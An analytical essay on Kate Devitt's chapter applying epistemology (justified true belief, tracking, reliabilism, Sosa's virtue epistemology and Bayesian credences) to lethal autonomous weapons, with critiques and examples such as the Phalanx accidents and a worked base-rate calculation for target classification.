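# Kate Devitt on Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems

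## The chapter's question and its definition of knowledge

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on one definition. Most of the debate about them is over ethical or legal questions, such as whether a machine may take a life at all and who is responsible when it kills the wrong person. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the philosopher Kate Devitt uses epistemology, the study of knowledge, to ask what a soldier, a machine or a team of both must know before a decision to use lethal force is justified. She wants standards that engineers could design weapons to meet and lawyers could test them against, whatever technology the weapons use.

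Devitt was Chief Scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems, an Australian defence research centre, from 2020 to 2023, according to her staff page at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT). In June 2026, Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* reported that the government had chosen her, under her present name, Kate Conroy, to lead the new institute. Her chapter is the fifteenth in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an Oxford University Press collection edited by Jai Galliott, Duncan MacIntosh and Jens David Ohlin. The volume's stated aim is to restore balance to a debate that has given the public a one-sided picture of "Killer Robots", and its opening part is titled "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons". Devitt's chapter is in the final part, on developing human control.

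Devitt developed her theory before applying it to weapons. Her doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *Homeostatic Epistemology* (2013), asked how agents with limited minds and poor information manage to do well. Her answer combined the view that knowledge is the product of a knower's competence with the view that rational belief comes in degrees and is adjusted to the evidence. Ernest Sosa directed the dissertation, and Devitt later made his account of knowledge the standard for lethal targeting.

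Devitt does not argue that autonomous weapons are or are not justified. She also sets aside two familiar objections: that death by autonomous weapon is undignified, and that people involved in drone warfare are too distant, physically and mentally, to act morally when controlling such weapons. Leaving out the dignity objection matters because if it is wrong in itself for an algorithm to decide that a person dies, it stays wrong however much the algorithm knows. Devitt's proposals are therefore useful only if that objection fails, or if states go ahead with the weapons anyway, which she expects them to do. She is not perfectly neutral, since she suggests that machines may eventually reason through parts of the law faster and more comprehensively than people, and counts that advantage in knowledge as a reason to consider using them.

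### A girl with a radio

Devitt opens with a story from *Army of None*, a 2018 book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. According to Burt's (2018) review of the book, Scharre's team was taking cover in the Afghan mountains in 2004 when a girl of five or six came past with a couple of goats. She circled them, glancing over often, and the soldiers realized that she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. The laws of war allowed them to shoot her, but they had no doubt that it would be wrong, and they moved off and regrouped somewhere safer. Scharre said in a 2019 lecture that a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have fired (Stanford News, 2019).

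Devitt infers from this that humans know when an action is right, while robots seem not to. She writes that an ethical weapon would need, at a minimum, to understand its situation, know right from wrong and act on that knowledge.

Understanding the situation is different from knowing right from wrong, though, and the story is mostly about right and wrong. The soldiers did have to discover that the child was a spotter and not just minding goats, but once they knew, they still held fire. A robot with flawless information about the radio would have known the same thing and, if Scharre is right, would have killed her. Yet the definition of knowledge that Devitt goes on to develop concerns the factual question of who is a civilian. She does say that her frameworks should work alongside some "moral apparatus", and the story illustrates well why they would have to, but it is a poor illustration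 of what the frameworks do by themselves.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons. Reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it can discriminate between combatants and non-combatants, and whether its effects stay under control. For a weapon that picks its own targets, whether it can discriminate becomes a question about what it can know. Devitt hopes that a theory of knowledge would make these reviews more systematic.

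The other demand is meaningful human control, the contested requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon to answer for what it does. Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, traces the phrase to a campaign group, also called Article 36, in 2013. Devitt quotes the 2018 report of the UN expert group on these weapons, in which delegations noted that an operator would have to know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that they suit the environment and have sufficient, reliable information about them. These requirements concern what the operator knows, but the passage doesn't define what would count as knowing.

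### Knowing that someone is a civilian

The dominant Western definition, which Devitt traces to Plato, is that knowledge is justified true belief. A person knows a claim when the claim is true, the person believes it, and the person has good grounds for it. Devitt puts the definition to work on a combatant who is looking at someone and has to tell whether that person is a civilian or a belligerent. The combatant knows that the person is a civilian if:

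- (a) the combatant accurately identifies the person as a civilian;
- (b) the combatant believes that this identification is accurate; and
- (c) the combatant is justified in believing so.

The wording differs slightly from the textbook version in that the belief is about the combatant's own identification, not simply about the person. The difference matters when a machine is involved, because in a team of soldier and software, one may identify the person while the other holds the belief.

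Devitt thinks a machine can have beliefs in a modest sense. She treats a belief as an internal state that represents how things stand and that, together with other states, leads the agent to act. On that view, a drone believes there is a hospital below if it carries a representation of a hospital and acts accordingly, even if it has no inner experience. She grants that artificial systems can copy the role of human belief "at least in theory", and that future AI may work quite differently. She uses the wider term "doxastic state" for an agent's attitude to what it believes, such as confidence, doubt or ignorance. She wants designers to build machines that report these states to people and act suitably in each.

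Devitt then considers what happens when the conditions fail. In her case of false belief, the combatant mistakes a belligerent for a civilian. She calls this the most significant threat to the combatant, since the belligerent may take the opportunity to attack. A later inquiry might find that the combatant's perception was at fault, or that the belligerent had hidden their status by wearing no uniform, traveling with a child, concealing weapons or feeding false data into intelligence networks.

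In the case of disbelief, the person is a civilian and the evidence for this is good, but it does not convince the combatant. The combatant may distrust the channel the report came through, or suspect that the person has a rifle under their jacket. A careful combatant looks for more evidence if the fighting leaves time. A less careful one may go from doubting that the person is a civilian to believing that the person is a belligerent, and then break international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. Something similar could happen in a machine if its camera software labels a figure correctly but another component gives that label too little weight to affect what the weapon does.

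An unjustified belief can be true only by luck. The combatant sees someone receiving help from Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, and concludes that this person is a civilian. The conclusion is true, but the charity also treats fighters, so the evidence doesn't justify it. Devitt's machine example is a drone that normally confirms a target using its own image recognition, a human operator, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) data. If someone knocks out its communications, the drone has only its camera and internal processing. It might still identify the target correctly, but that may no longer amount to knowledge, and Devitt says the drone may have to withdraw.

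Set side by side, the cases leave a gap.

| Case | Identification accurate? | Believed? | Justified? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | yes | yes | yes | a civilian, identified on good evidence |
| False belief | no | yes | no | a belligerent whom the combatant takes for a civilian |
| Disbelief | yes | no | yes | a sound report that the combatant distrusts |
| Unjustified belief | yes | yes | no | a patient of Médecins Sans Frontières |
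| Honest mistake | no | yes | yes | none in Devitt's scheme |

Devitt defines a false belief as lacking justification as well as truth. Her table therefore has no row for a combatant who weighs good evidence properly and is still wrong. This is odd, because the inquiry she describes would exist largely to distinguish a soldier deceived by a skilled disguise, who has not obviously reasoned badly, from one who did not bother to look. She later relies on the same distinction when she writes that armies manage errors so long as combatants did their best to follow IHL and could not have foreseen the mistake.

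Devitt can't easily defend her table by holding, as some philosophers would, that a false belief is never fully justified. One of the theories she later recommends ties justification to processes that usually produce true beliefs, and such a process can sometimes produce a justified belief that is false. The missing row for justified false beliefs is better read as a mistake in the setup than as a doctrine, but it makes the scheme less useful to the reviewers it is intended to help. An inspector who finds that a weapon misidentified someone needs to know whether the identification had poor grounds, which calls for repair, or good grounds and bad luck, which calls for a decision about how much bad luck to tolerate.

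The content of the belief also matters. Lawyers would describe the goat-herding girl as a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, who loses her protection from attack while she does so. A true and well-grounded belief that she was a civilian would therefore not have settled whether the law protected her.

### The tank and the forged feed

A belief can meet all three conditions and still fall short of knowledge. Devitt gives the example of a combatant in a tank who is aiming at a building, a lawful military target. An ISR feed that has been accurate in the past shows people walking in front of the building. But an adversary has intercepted the feed and is sending false data to make the combatant hold fire, and neither she nor her command has noticed. By coincidence, civilians really are walking past at that moment.

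Her belief is true, and the feed's record gives her good grounds for it, but few people would say she has knowledge. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 used such examples to argue against the traditional definition. These examples seem less contrived in war than they can in a seminar, because one side is trying to plant beliefs in the other, and a planted belief will sometimes be true.

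This matters even though she holds fire and nobody dies, because her decision does not depend on who is actually in the street. The same forged pictures would have stopped her if the street had been full of fighters, and an adversary who controlled the feed could just as easily have shown her an empty street.

Devitt turns to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1981 proposed that knowledge must "track" the facts. For the combatant in the tank, Nozick's conditions come out as follows:

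- (a) the person is a civilian;
- (b) the combatant believes that the person is a civilian;
- (c) if the person were not a civilian, the combatant would not believe it;
- (d) if the person were a civilian, the combatant would believe it.

The definition keeps truth and belief but replaces justification with two conditions on what the person would believe in other circumstances. Philosophers usually call these sensitivity (c) and adherence (d). To test sensitivity, we change the fact and keep everything else as close as possible to the way it was. If there were no civilians in the street, the adversary's broadcast would still show them, because it does not depend on who is there, and the combatant would still believe they were there. Condition (c) fails, so she does not know. Adherence can hold in this example, because as long as the forger keeps sending pictures of civilians, she will believe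 civilians are there whenever they are. Pictures of an empty street would make (d) fail, and would be far more dangerous.

These conditions suit machines rather well because a test team can stage them. The team can replace the civilian with a fighter, keep the rest of the scene the same and see whether the label changes. It can then put the civilian back, add dust or bad light, and see whether the original label returns. Devitt's own, more general conclusion is that adversaries will try to make autonomous weapons believe the wrong things, so designers must put significant effort into making those beliefs track reality.

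Sensitivity is a strict standard, however, and Devitt does not say how strict. Suppose that a combatant watches a farmer at work in a region where insurgents dress as farmers. Nobody has tampered with anything, the evidence is good, and the man really is a farmer. If he were not a civilian, he might well be an insurgent dressed as a farmer, and the combatant would still take him for a civilian. By condition (c), she does not know that he is a farmer, and neither would anyone else relying on what can be seen from a distance. In a war against fighters without uniforms, almost no belief that someone is a civilian would meet this condition. This would be disastrous if a weapon had to know that people were civilians before sparing them. The sensible reply is that sparing someone does not require knowledge, which leaves open what does require it.

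### Believing that someone is a fighter

In every case that Devitt checks against the conditions for knowledge, the belief is that a person is a civilian. If that belief is false, the soldier is in danger. Critics of these weapons worry most about the opposite error, mistaking a civilian for a combatant, which comes up in those cases only in Devitt's remark about where disbelief may lead. Later in the chapter she describes someone who knows that two combatants are inside an abandoned building and can cite earlier surveillance and matching boot prints, but that belief is true. Her conditions can also be applied to the belief that a person is a belligerent. A combatant knows this if the identification is accurate, the combatant believes it, and the belief is justified. If the identification is inaccurate, a civilian may be killed.

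Jack Murphy, a veteran of the US Army's Rangers and Special Forces, has described how little evidence such a belief can rest on. Murphy said, as Responsible Statecraft reported in 2021, that the Taliban had been dismantling cell phone towers in Afghanistan for years, so insurgents and civilians alike used walkie-talkies. Yet by 2018, he said, "just touching a radio at some point" could meet the rules for a strike. A belief formed this way fails Nozick's sensitivity condition even when it is true, because the watcher would still believe the man with the radio was a fighter if he were a civilian. A strike on a real insurgent would then be right by luck, much like the conclusion about the Médecins Sans Frontières patient. A machine that applied the same rule without error would still mistake civilians with radios for fighters.

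The honest mistake, a justified but false belief, is the row that Devitt leaves out, and it also matters more in this direction. In February 2010 US forces in Afghanistan were watching a convoy that carried more than thirty men, women and children, according to Andrew Cockburn in HuffPost's *Kill Chain*. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes how suspicion reinforced itself before the strike. The exchanges between the crew of a Predator drone and the controller on the ground grew more ominous, and Afghan soldiers with the Americans added that "nobody comes down from there at night with lights on". Families, commanders and courts all need to know whether the people watching were careless or reasoned fairly from misleading evidence. That distinction is impossible to draw in a scheme that defines every false belief as unjustified.

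A forged feed can also be accurate by coincidence. If an adversary's fake pictures show fighters in a building and fighters happen to be there, the strike hits a lawful target, and an after-action report might record a success. But the next forgery could show fighters in a clinic where there are none.

Reversing the cases also reveals an asymmetry that Devitt's definition alone does not contain. A soldier who mistakes a fighter for a civilian may be killed, but she can often keep watching, take cover or withdraw, as Scharre's team did, whereas she cannot take back a shot. So there is a case for requiring her to know, or come close to knowing, that a person is a fighter before she shoots, while letting doubt suffice for holding fire. On that reading, the farmer is no longer a problem for the definition, because the soldier can hold fire without knowing that he is a farmer if she does not know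 that he is a fighter.

### Whose knowledge counts

Devitt works in the Western philosophical tradition in which she trained. She acknowledges that it is only one of many and recommends that both she and her readers look into others. She mentions ethnoepistemology, the study of how different cultures think about knowledge, and the Geography of Philosophy project.

Williams, writing in the same year but not in reply to her, thinks this sort of narrowness damages the whole debate about meaningful human control. He argues that both advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons assume the "human" in that phrase is Western, white, male, rational and a holder of individual rights. This leaves out the people most likely to live under such weapons, who already have the most experience of armed drones. Williams reports finding no interest in how these people think about control, what rules they would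 set or which tasks they would allow a machine to do. He proposes research led by their communities. He also points to traditions, including Daoism, Confucianism and Andean thought, that locate a person's agency and moral standing in relationships rather than in a separate individual.

His complaint about missing evidence applies to Devitt's cases, which treat civilians only as people to learn about, not as sources of knowledge. Whether a radio or headlights on a mountain road at night mean anything depends on local circumstances, which residents can explain better than a sensor can. An analyst who had asked why everyone in a valley carried a walkie-talkie would have had better grounds for belief by Devitt's own Western standard. Local testimony would not prevent every mistake, however. In the convoy case, Afghan soldiers helped to deepen the suspicion.

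The philosophical half of the criticism is harder to assess. Williams calls his outline of relational thought very provisional, and he gives no example of a belief about a target that would count as knowledge on one view but not on the other. He also does not ask anyone to discard the existing work. So far, his argument gives a reason to doubt that Devitt's conditions are the only ones worth having, but it does not offer a replacement set.

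## Three accounts of what justifies a belief

Every definition of knowledge that Devitt applies to soldiers requires belief, so a machine can know that someone is a civilian only if it can believe it. Devitt uses a modest sense of belief, in which a drone can believe that there is a hospital below. This sense combines the older ideas of representationalism, which holds that a belief depicts the world, and functionalism, which holds that a state is a belief because of its causes and effects.

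In her dissertation, Devitt also required beliefs to work either like sentences, whose parts can be recombined, or like maps, on which moving one point changes its distance from all the others. She therefore denied that sea slugs and bacteria have beliefs, however complex their reactions. She was willing to grant beliefs to prairie dogs, whose alarm calls distinguish the color of a person's clothes and whether that person has ever come with a gun. By this standard, a landmine has no belief about who stepped on it. A drone might have a belief if it records that an armed man is at the north gate, combines this with its other records, and revises it on detecting that the man is unarmed.

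In an artificial neural network, such a record is a vector, a list of numbers. Devitt gives invented vectors for "cat" and "dog" that are nearly the same because the animals have much in common. She accepts that contemporary networks are complex enough to represent the world, but she doubts that they help to explain consciousness or, perhaps, reflective knowledge. Her uncertainty about reflective knowledge matters because she later requires such knowledge for lethal targeting.

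### Knowing that and knowing how

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A soldier has the first kind of knowledge when he or she knows that medical trucks carry red crosses and that hospitals are protected places. Riding a bicycle is an example of the second kind, and Devitt also includes the ability of a ship's automatic gun to track incoming missiles. An AI system can learn to follow a path or play a game even if no layer of its network represents particular facts about the task.

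Devitt thinks many capabilities of autonomous weapons should be judged by behavior, just as watching people cycle is a better test of whether they can ride than asking them to describe it. Evaluators would run the system through many simulated actions and compare what it does with what ethics and law require.

Devitt's use of know-how in the chapter fits awkwardly with her definition of knowledge. Telling fighters from civilians is a skill, but the result is a true or false claim about a particular person. In her dissertation, Devitt set know-how aside and dealt only with claims of this kind. The chapter brings know-how back without explaining how it relates to the three theories she recommends, all of which are about belief. The obvious link is that skills produce beliefs, and a belief can be justified by the skill that produced it.

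### Reliabilism and the black box

People who review a weapon may be unable to see why its software gave a particular answer. Devitt's example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its developers could not identify how it evaluated a position and picked a move. She lists three responses to such black boxes: that they are unethical and states should ban them, that they are unethical but necessary, or that they can be ethical under the right framework. She proposes reliabilism as that framework.

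Reliabilism keeps truth and belief as conditions of knowledge and adds a third, that a reliable process produced the belief. The believer doesn't have to be able to explain the process. We can trust a thermometer without understanding it, because other people can check its readings. Justification comes in degrees, since some processes are more reliable than others.

Complex agents are reliable only to the extent that their parts are. Devitt uses face recognition to show this in her dissertation. People with prosopagnosia cannot consciously recognize faces they know, although their skin may still respond to those faces. People with Capgras delusion recognize a spouse's face but lack the feeling of familiarity, and conclude that the spouse is an impostor. Similarly, a weapon's detection, tracking or classification could fail while the other two still work, so engineers should test them separately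 as well as together.

The main objection to reliabilism is the generality problem. We can describe the process that produces a belief broadly or narrowly, and its reliability depends on which description we use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier is right in 98% of all trials, in 80% of trials at dusk, and in 60% of trials at dusk with people carrying long tools. At dusk, it labels a man carrying a hoe as a fighter. All three figures apply to the process that produced this label, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing which one determines whether the belief that he is a fighter is justified.

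Devitt leaves the problem unresolved. In a note, she cites Michael Bishop's argument that it arises for every theory of justification, not just reliabilism. If he is right, the problem is no reason to prefer a rival theory, but a test team still has to choose a figure. The team could sensibly take it from the narrowest conditions that change the error rate and for which it has enough trials. To find those conditions, it needs some idea of what the network responds to. It won't test hoes, for example, unless someone thinks of them. So under reliabilism, reviewers don't need an explanation of each decision, but they still need some understanding of the system.

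They also need an independent way to check the answers. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never looked into whether it is. She reads "F", believes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this repeatedly, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Every step uses a reliable method, but she never checks the gauge against anything else. The paper's remedy is to require that a method agree sufficiently with the believer's other methods. A weapon has the same problem as Roxanne if its record of success consists of its own past labels. Someone has to find out by other means who the people it labelled were.

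### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa treats a belief as a performance, like an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. If a skilled archer's arrow hits only because a gust of wind pushed it, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Devitt applies these terms to a firefighting drone, whose drop is apt when the retardant lands on the fire because of good programming and thorough testing.

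Likewise, an apt belief is true because of the believer's competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa takes a competence to be a disposition that would make success at least highly likely in appropriately normal conditions. This account explains why the combatant in the tank with the forged feed lacks knowledge. She interprets the pictures competently, but her belief is true because civilians happen to be there, so it isn't apt.

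Because the theory refers to normal conditions, a test team also has to specify where a skill is supposed to work, which is part of answering the generality problem. This is harder in war, because the enemy is trying to make conditions abnormal. Devitt thinks the theory suits machines that learn, since engineers can train them in constrained settings and then add complexity as the machines become more competent.

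Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge, which need not involve reflection. Devitt's example is a fighter pilot who has learned over many hours to evade detection but can't describe the method. Reflective knowledge adds an understanding of how one formed the belief and how far to trust it. The observer who can cite boot prints outside the abandoned building has reflective knowledge.

Devitt pairs these levels with two kinds of thinking that psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman describe. System 1 is quick and automatic, as when we hear hostility in a voice. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when we check a complicated argument. She assigns System 1 to fast-moving operations. System 2 is for risky or legally difficult decisions and for slower operations in which other people review the decision.

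Speed and risk don't always divide so neatly, since a missile closing on a ship calls for a decision that is both fast and dangerous. The pairing also describes people, whereas a computer might check where its belief came from in milliseconds and without anything like effort. Sosa's distinction depends on whether the computer has a sound grasp of its own reliability, not on how long the check takes.

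### Decoys and lucky hits

A person's surroundings can also make a true belief lucky. In a thought experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Henry looks at a barn and correctly believes that it is one. He doesn't know that nearly all the other apparent barns in the area are fakes. Duncan Pritchard argues that Henry's belief is apt, since he is looking at a real barn with good eyes, but that he doesn't know it's a barn, since he would have mistaken any of the fakes for a real one. Some philosophers reply that the belief isn't apt, and others that Henry does know. In experiments, most non-philosophers say that he knows.

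There are military versions of this case. A drone could correctly identify the only real tank in a field of inflatable ones, or the only fighter in a village of farmers it can't tell apart from him. In the second case, whether or not we call this knowledge, the drone would have identified a farmer as a fighter just as readily.

Sosa's two levels of knowledge provide the best reply. He describes a man, Jim, who sees a red surface in a room where a jokester controls the surface and the lighting. As Devitt reports it, Sosa allows Jim animal knowledge that the surface is red, but not reflective knowledge, because Jim doesn't realize that the conditions are tricky. Reflective knowledge includes a competent assessment of the risk of being wrong. To have it, a drone would need to recognize when it was among decoys, or among farmers it couldn't tell from fighters.

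Devitt's own reply is that beliefs are not much like arrows. An archer loses control once the arrow leaves the bow, but an agent can keep revising a belief. She likens this to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which corrects its course by comparing the ground below with stored maps.

Sosa put a counterexample to Devitt. Someone solemnly promises to meet you, forgets, and then turns up at the right time and place to buy ice cream. Your belief that they would come was competent, but true only by luck, and no feedback could have corrected it beforehand. Devitt answers that if the forgetting was predictable, your belief was not fully justified, and if a sudden stroke caused it, your belief was justified but still wasn't knowledge. Her answer seems right, but it means that feedback reduces luck without removing it.

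She also writes that a lack of knowledge is "often no big deal" when the process was competent. Her example is a driver who expects the remaining fuel to last 25 miles when it will last only 20. That mistake does no harm if the driver is about to refuel anyway, but a mistake about who is a fighter can get someone killed.

### Checking the checker

If a belief needs backing from a further belief about its source, that further belief may need backing too, and so on without end. A reliabilist can stop the regress, because a reliably formed belief is justified without support from any other belief. Devitt adds that each higher level widens the range of conditions in which we can trust the agent, but that nobody has to keep adding levels. Only a limited set of beliefs has to fit together well enough for the agent's goal. She admits that we don't understand how an agent picks out the relevant set.

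Devitt would also require no more justification for knowledge than the subject's capacity to compute, attend and infer allows. This limit is reasonable for people, who could otherwise know very little. It has an odd result for weapons, because a drone with a weaker processor would need less justification for its belief to count as knowledge. Designers would do better to base the required justification on the consequences of the belief being false.

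Alvin Goldman and Hilary Kornblith doubt that a second layer adds anything. If apt belief is too weak, they see no reason why an apt belief about an apt belief should be stronger. Kornblith adapts a story about Norman, a clairvoyant who forms true beliefs about where the US president is but has no idea how. Even if Norman also has an apt belief that these beliefs are apt, he can defend them only by saying that he believes they are apt. Kornblith concludes that reflective knowledge built in this way is just two layers of animal knowledge.

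Devitt replies that Norman lacks feedback. He can't report how his earlier predictions turned out, so his second belief has no support either. This is a good reply, and it implies that a machine's self-check must include a record of how often labels like the current one proved correct in similar light and at a similar range. That record adds new evidence, while a confidence score that a network computes from the same image as its label may add little.

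Feeling sure is also a poor guide. Devitt imagines two experienced sailors, Dauntless and her cautious brother Diffident. Dauntless is certain she saw lighthouse flashes 15 seconds apart, which would mean they had passed Cape Lookout. They are actually near Cape Hatteras, whose light flashes every 7.5 seconds. Diffident correctly believes this, but he isn't confident and defers to her. Devitt concludes that an agent's degree of confidence matters a great deal over the long run, and she turns to Bayesian epistemology to account for it.

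### Credences and Bayes' rule

Bayesians represent how strongly an agent believes something as a credence, a number from 0 to 1. In Devitt's example, a hunter hears a noise in the woods and assigns a credence of 0.4 to a raccoon, 0.4 to a squirrel and 0.2 to a deer. When something then scratches its way up a tree, the hunter rules out a deer and raises the other two credences to 0.5 each.

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. For the belief that a person is a fighter, after a sensor has flagged that person as one, it runs:

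P(fighter | flag) = P(flag | fighter) × P(fighter) ÷ [P(flag | fighter) × P(fighter) + P(flag | civilian) × P(civilian)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(fighter) is the prior probability, the agent's credence before the flag. The result is the credence the agent should have afterwards.

Suppose, in an example that is not Devitt's, that 5% of the people at a site are fighters. A classifier flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95), which is only 50%. Civilians outnumber fighters 19 to 1, so the classifier flags as many civilians as fighters.

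Now add a second and a third sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes have nothing to do with one another. With 40,000 people at the site, 2,000 of them fighters, the numbers come out like this:

| Sensors that all flag the person | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Probability that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,900 | 1,900 | 50% |
| Two | 1,805 | 95 | 95% |
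| Three | about 1,715 | about 5 | about 99.7% |

Requiring all three flags also lets about 285 fighters, or 14%, go unflagged.

This improvement depends entirely on the sensors being independent. If the second sensor merely repeats the first one's feed, it will flag everyone the first one flagged, including civilians, and the probability will stay at 50%. Software that treated the two as independent would report 95%. An adversary who forged the feed would falsify both sensors' results.

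Devitt discusses the same point for witnesses. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that agreement among independent and somewhat reliable witnesses can make a claim highly probable, even if each report alone is weak. Devitt adds, following Erik Olsson, that combining reports doesn't help if each one is worthless. People may also agree just because an answer is obvious, as when westerners asked to name a fruit say "banana". Two classifiers trained on the same pictures could agree in this way about a hoe.

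Devitt claims three advantages for the Bayesian approach over traditional epistemology. It includes decision theory, which recommends actions by combining probabilities with what the agent wants. It allows degrees of belief, not just belief or its absence. It also lets uncertain observations change a belief gradually. In the illustration, a single flag doesn't give a machine knowledge, but a credence of 50% is a strong reason to look again. To apply decision theory, someone must still judge how bad each error would be, which Bayes' rule can't determine.

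### Where the first number comes from

The usual objection is that the agent needs some way to choose the prior. The principle of indifference, which Devitt mentions as a rule for agents with no evidence, gives every option the same probability. Applied to "fighter" and "civilian", it sets the prior at 50%, so a machine that knew nothing about a village would start as if half its people were fighters. One flag would then raise the probability that a person is a fighter to 95%, whereas the same flag from the same sensor gave 50% when the prior came from a count of the people there.

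Devitt takes a better rule from Kahneman: start with a plausible base rate, the share of such people in the population, and then question how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. People find this hard. Many people, when told that a stranger on the New York subway is reading the *Economist*, guess that she has a PhD rather than no college degree, although far more passengers have no degree. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that people do better when they can see base rates and the problem uses frequencies, which is a reason to show an operator counts like those in the table.

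When nobody knows the base rate, Devitt suggests choosing a prior that fits the agent's other justified beliefs. This helps only if those beliefs are sound. If a crew already suspects everyone in a valley, a high prior that any person there is hostile will fit the crew's beliefs even if the suspicion is wrong.

Bayesians can also reply that enough evidence makes the prior matter less. If only 1% of the people at the site are fighters, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is about 16% after one flag, 78% after two, and 98.6% after three. At a site where 5% are fighters, three flags give 99.7%, which is close. But the share of civilians among people with three flags is still about five times as high at the 1% site, and three independent sensors may be hard to find. A prior of zero is worse, because no evidence can change it, as when a system's designers rule out the possibility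 of a civilian carrying a radio.

Even a well-founded credence doesn't settle whether the agent knows. Devitt imagines a police officer investigating a robbery at a café. The officer thinks that a barista or waitress probably took the cash, or that someone misplaced it, but gives a low credence to the idea that a retired customer stole it. The retiree did steal it, so the officer's hunch was true. She reached it by careful reasoning rather than luck, yet it seems wrong to say that she knew. Devitt concludes that virtue epistemology needs a way to handle degrees of belief, and that Bayesian epistemology can't explain when someone has knowledge.

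## The combined design and the standard for lethal action

Virtue epistemology and Bayesian epistemology each supply something the other lacks, so a designer might want to use both. Devitt imagines three autonomous systems to work out what this would mean.

The virtue system acts only when it has knowledge. Engineers would have to train it to be highly competent at a narrow job, and nobody should trust it outside that job. Devitt's real-world example is the Phalanx, the automatic gun that defends ships against missiles.

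The Bayesian system acts on rational credence, which may fall short of knowledge. As an example, Devitt imagines a driverless supply vehicle that plans a route, predicts how other objects will move and keeps revising its path to avoid them. It can't foresee every collision, but an authority might certify it for a constrained environment where the risk of a harmful collision is very low.

The hybrid system is a drone that uses its credences to navigate and to classify what its camera sees, and it continues its mission while uncertain. For a high-risk action, "such as targeting with lethal intent", the standard changes to reflective knowledge, Sosa's higher level. The drone then runs further checks within its own systems and brings in "appropriate human input and control" under IHL.

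Human soldiers resemble the Bayesian system in this scheme, since they sometimes have to use lethal force on beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Under the hybrid, a machine would therefore have to meet a stricter standard than a person. Devitt expects regulators to require this too, because a flaw in one machine could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies. But copying software also multiplies its successes, so the stronger worry is that the copies all fail in the same way. A thousand copies of one classifier may all mistake a man's hoe for a rifle, whereas some soldiers in a company will recognize the hoe and correct the others.

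### Phalanx and Tomahawk

In automatic mode, the Phalanx uses radar to find, track and fire at whatever meets its criteria. These include whether the object is approaching the ship, whether it could maneuver to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. Devitt calls the gun's actions safe because only human-made offensive weapons could meet the criteria. She adds that people change the settings if an incident occurs.

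The gun has been involved in serious accidents. In October 1989 the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone in an exercise, then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. In June 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it, after an officer gave the order to fire too early. Both crew members ejected and survived.

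The 1996 accident is consistent with Devitt's reason for calling the gun safe, since an A-6 is a human-made offensive weapon, but it shows that the reason is too weak. Speed and direction indicate what sort of thing is approaching, but not whose it is or whether people are on board. In 1989 the gun was tracking the right object, but its criteria didn't account for the ship beyond it. These accidents don't make the Phalanx a bad weapon, since a ship under missile attack has only seconds to respond. But the gun fires when an object meets its criteria, and an object can meet them even when the gun lacks necessary information.

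The Tomahawk cruise missile is a worse example of the hybrid. Devitt chooses it because it corrects its own course and operators can redirect it in flight, but she also writes that it is programmed to persist to "a human-selected target". People have decided what to strike, and nothing in her description has the missile apply a stricter standard as it arrives. It therefore illustrates only the low-risk half of the hybrid, with a human decision in place of the other half. A better example would be a weapon that picked its own target and then held fire because its grounds for striking weren't good enough. Devitt comes close to this when she asks whether a projectile should be able to abort its mission after a child walks into the targeted building.

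### Building reflection out of probabilities

Devitt suggests that a future weapon might achieve reflective knowledge through hierarchically nested probabilistic models. The lowest level deals with particular experiences, the middle level with theories about a set of cases, and the top level with abstract generalizations. Every level uses the same kind of probabilistic reasoning, and what the machine learns at a higher level limits how it interprets evidence at lower levels.

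The philosopher Nelson Goodman used bags of marbles to illustrate the idea. Someone who empties several bags and finds that the marbles in each are all one color learns that bags tend to hold marbles of a single color. If they then draw one blue marble from a new bag, they will expect the rest to be blue.

Similarly, a drone might record that a man is holding a radio and use a theory that people with radios in this valley are usually insurgents. With only these two levels, it might apply the same theory in the next valley. With a third level, it could have learned that a radio is weak evidence about its owner where the phone network is down, and it would give the radio less weight there.

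In her dissertation, Devitt defines what would turn credences into knowledge. A credence is rational if reliable processes produce it in line with the rules of probability. An agent with a rational credence in a claim knows that claim if:

- the credence passes a threshold for belief, so that the agent acts as though the claim were true, and the claim is true;
- the claim coheres with a good enough set of relevant beliefs; and
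- the agent coordinates those beliefs to serve its aims as a whole.

Each condition raises a difficulty when applied to lethal targeting. The threshold condition links belief to action, which makes sense for people in everyday life. But in the hybrid, knowledge is supposed to settle whether the drone may act. If a belief counts as knowledge only when the drone is prepared to act on it, and the drone may act only on knowledge, the definition doesn't help a designer decide where to set the threshold.

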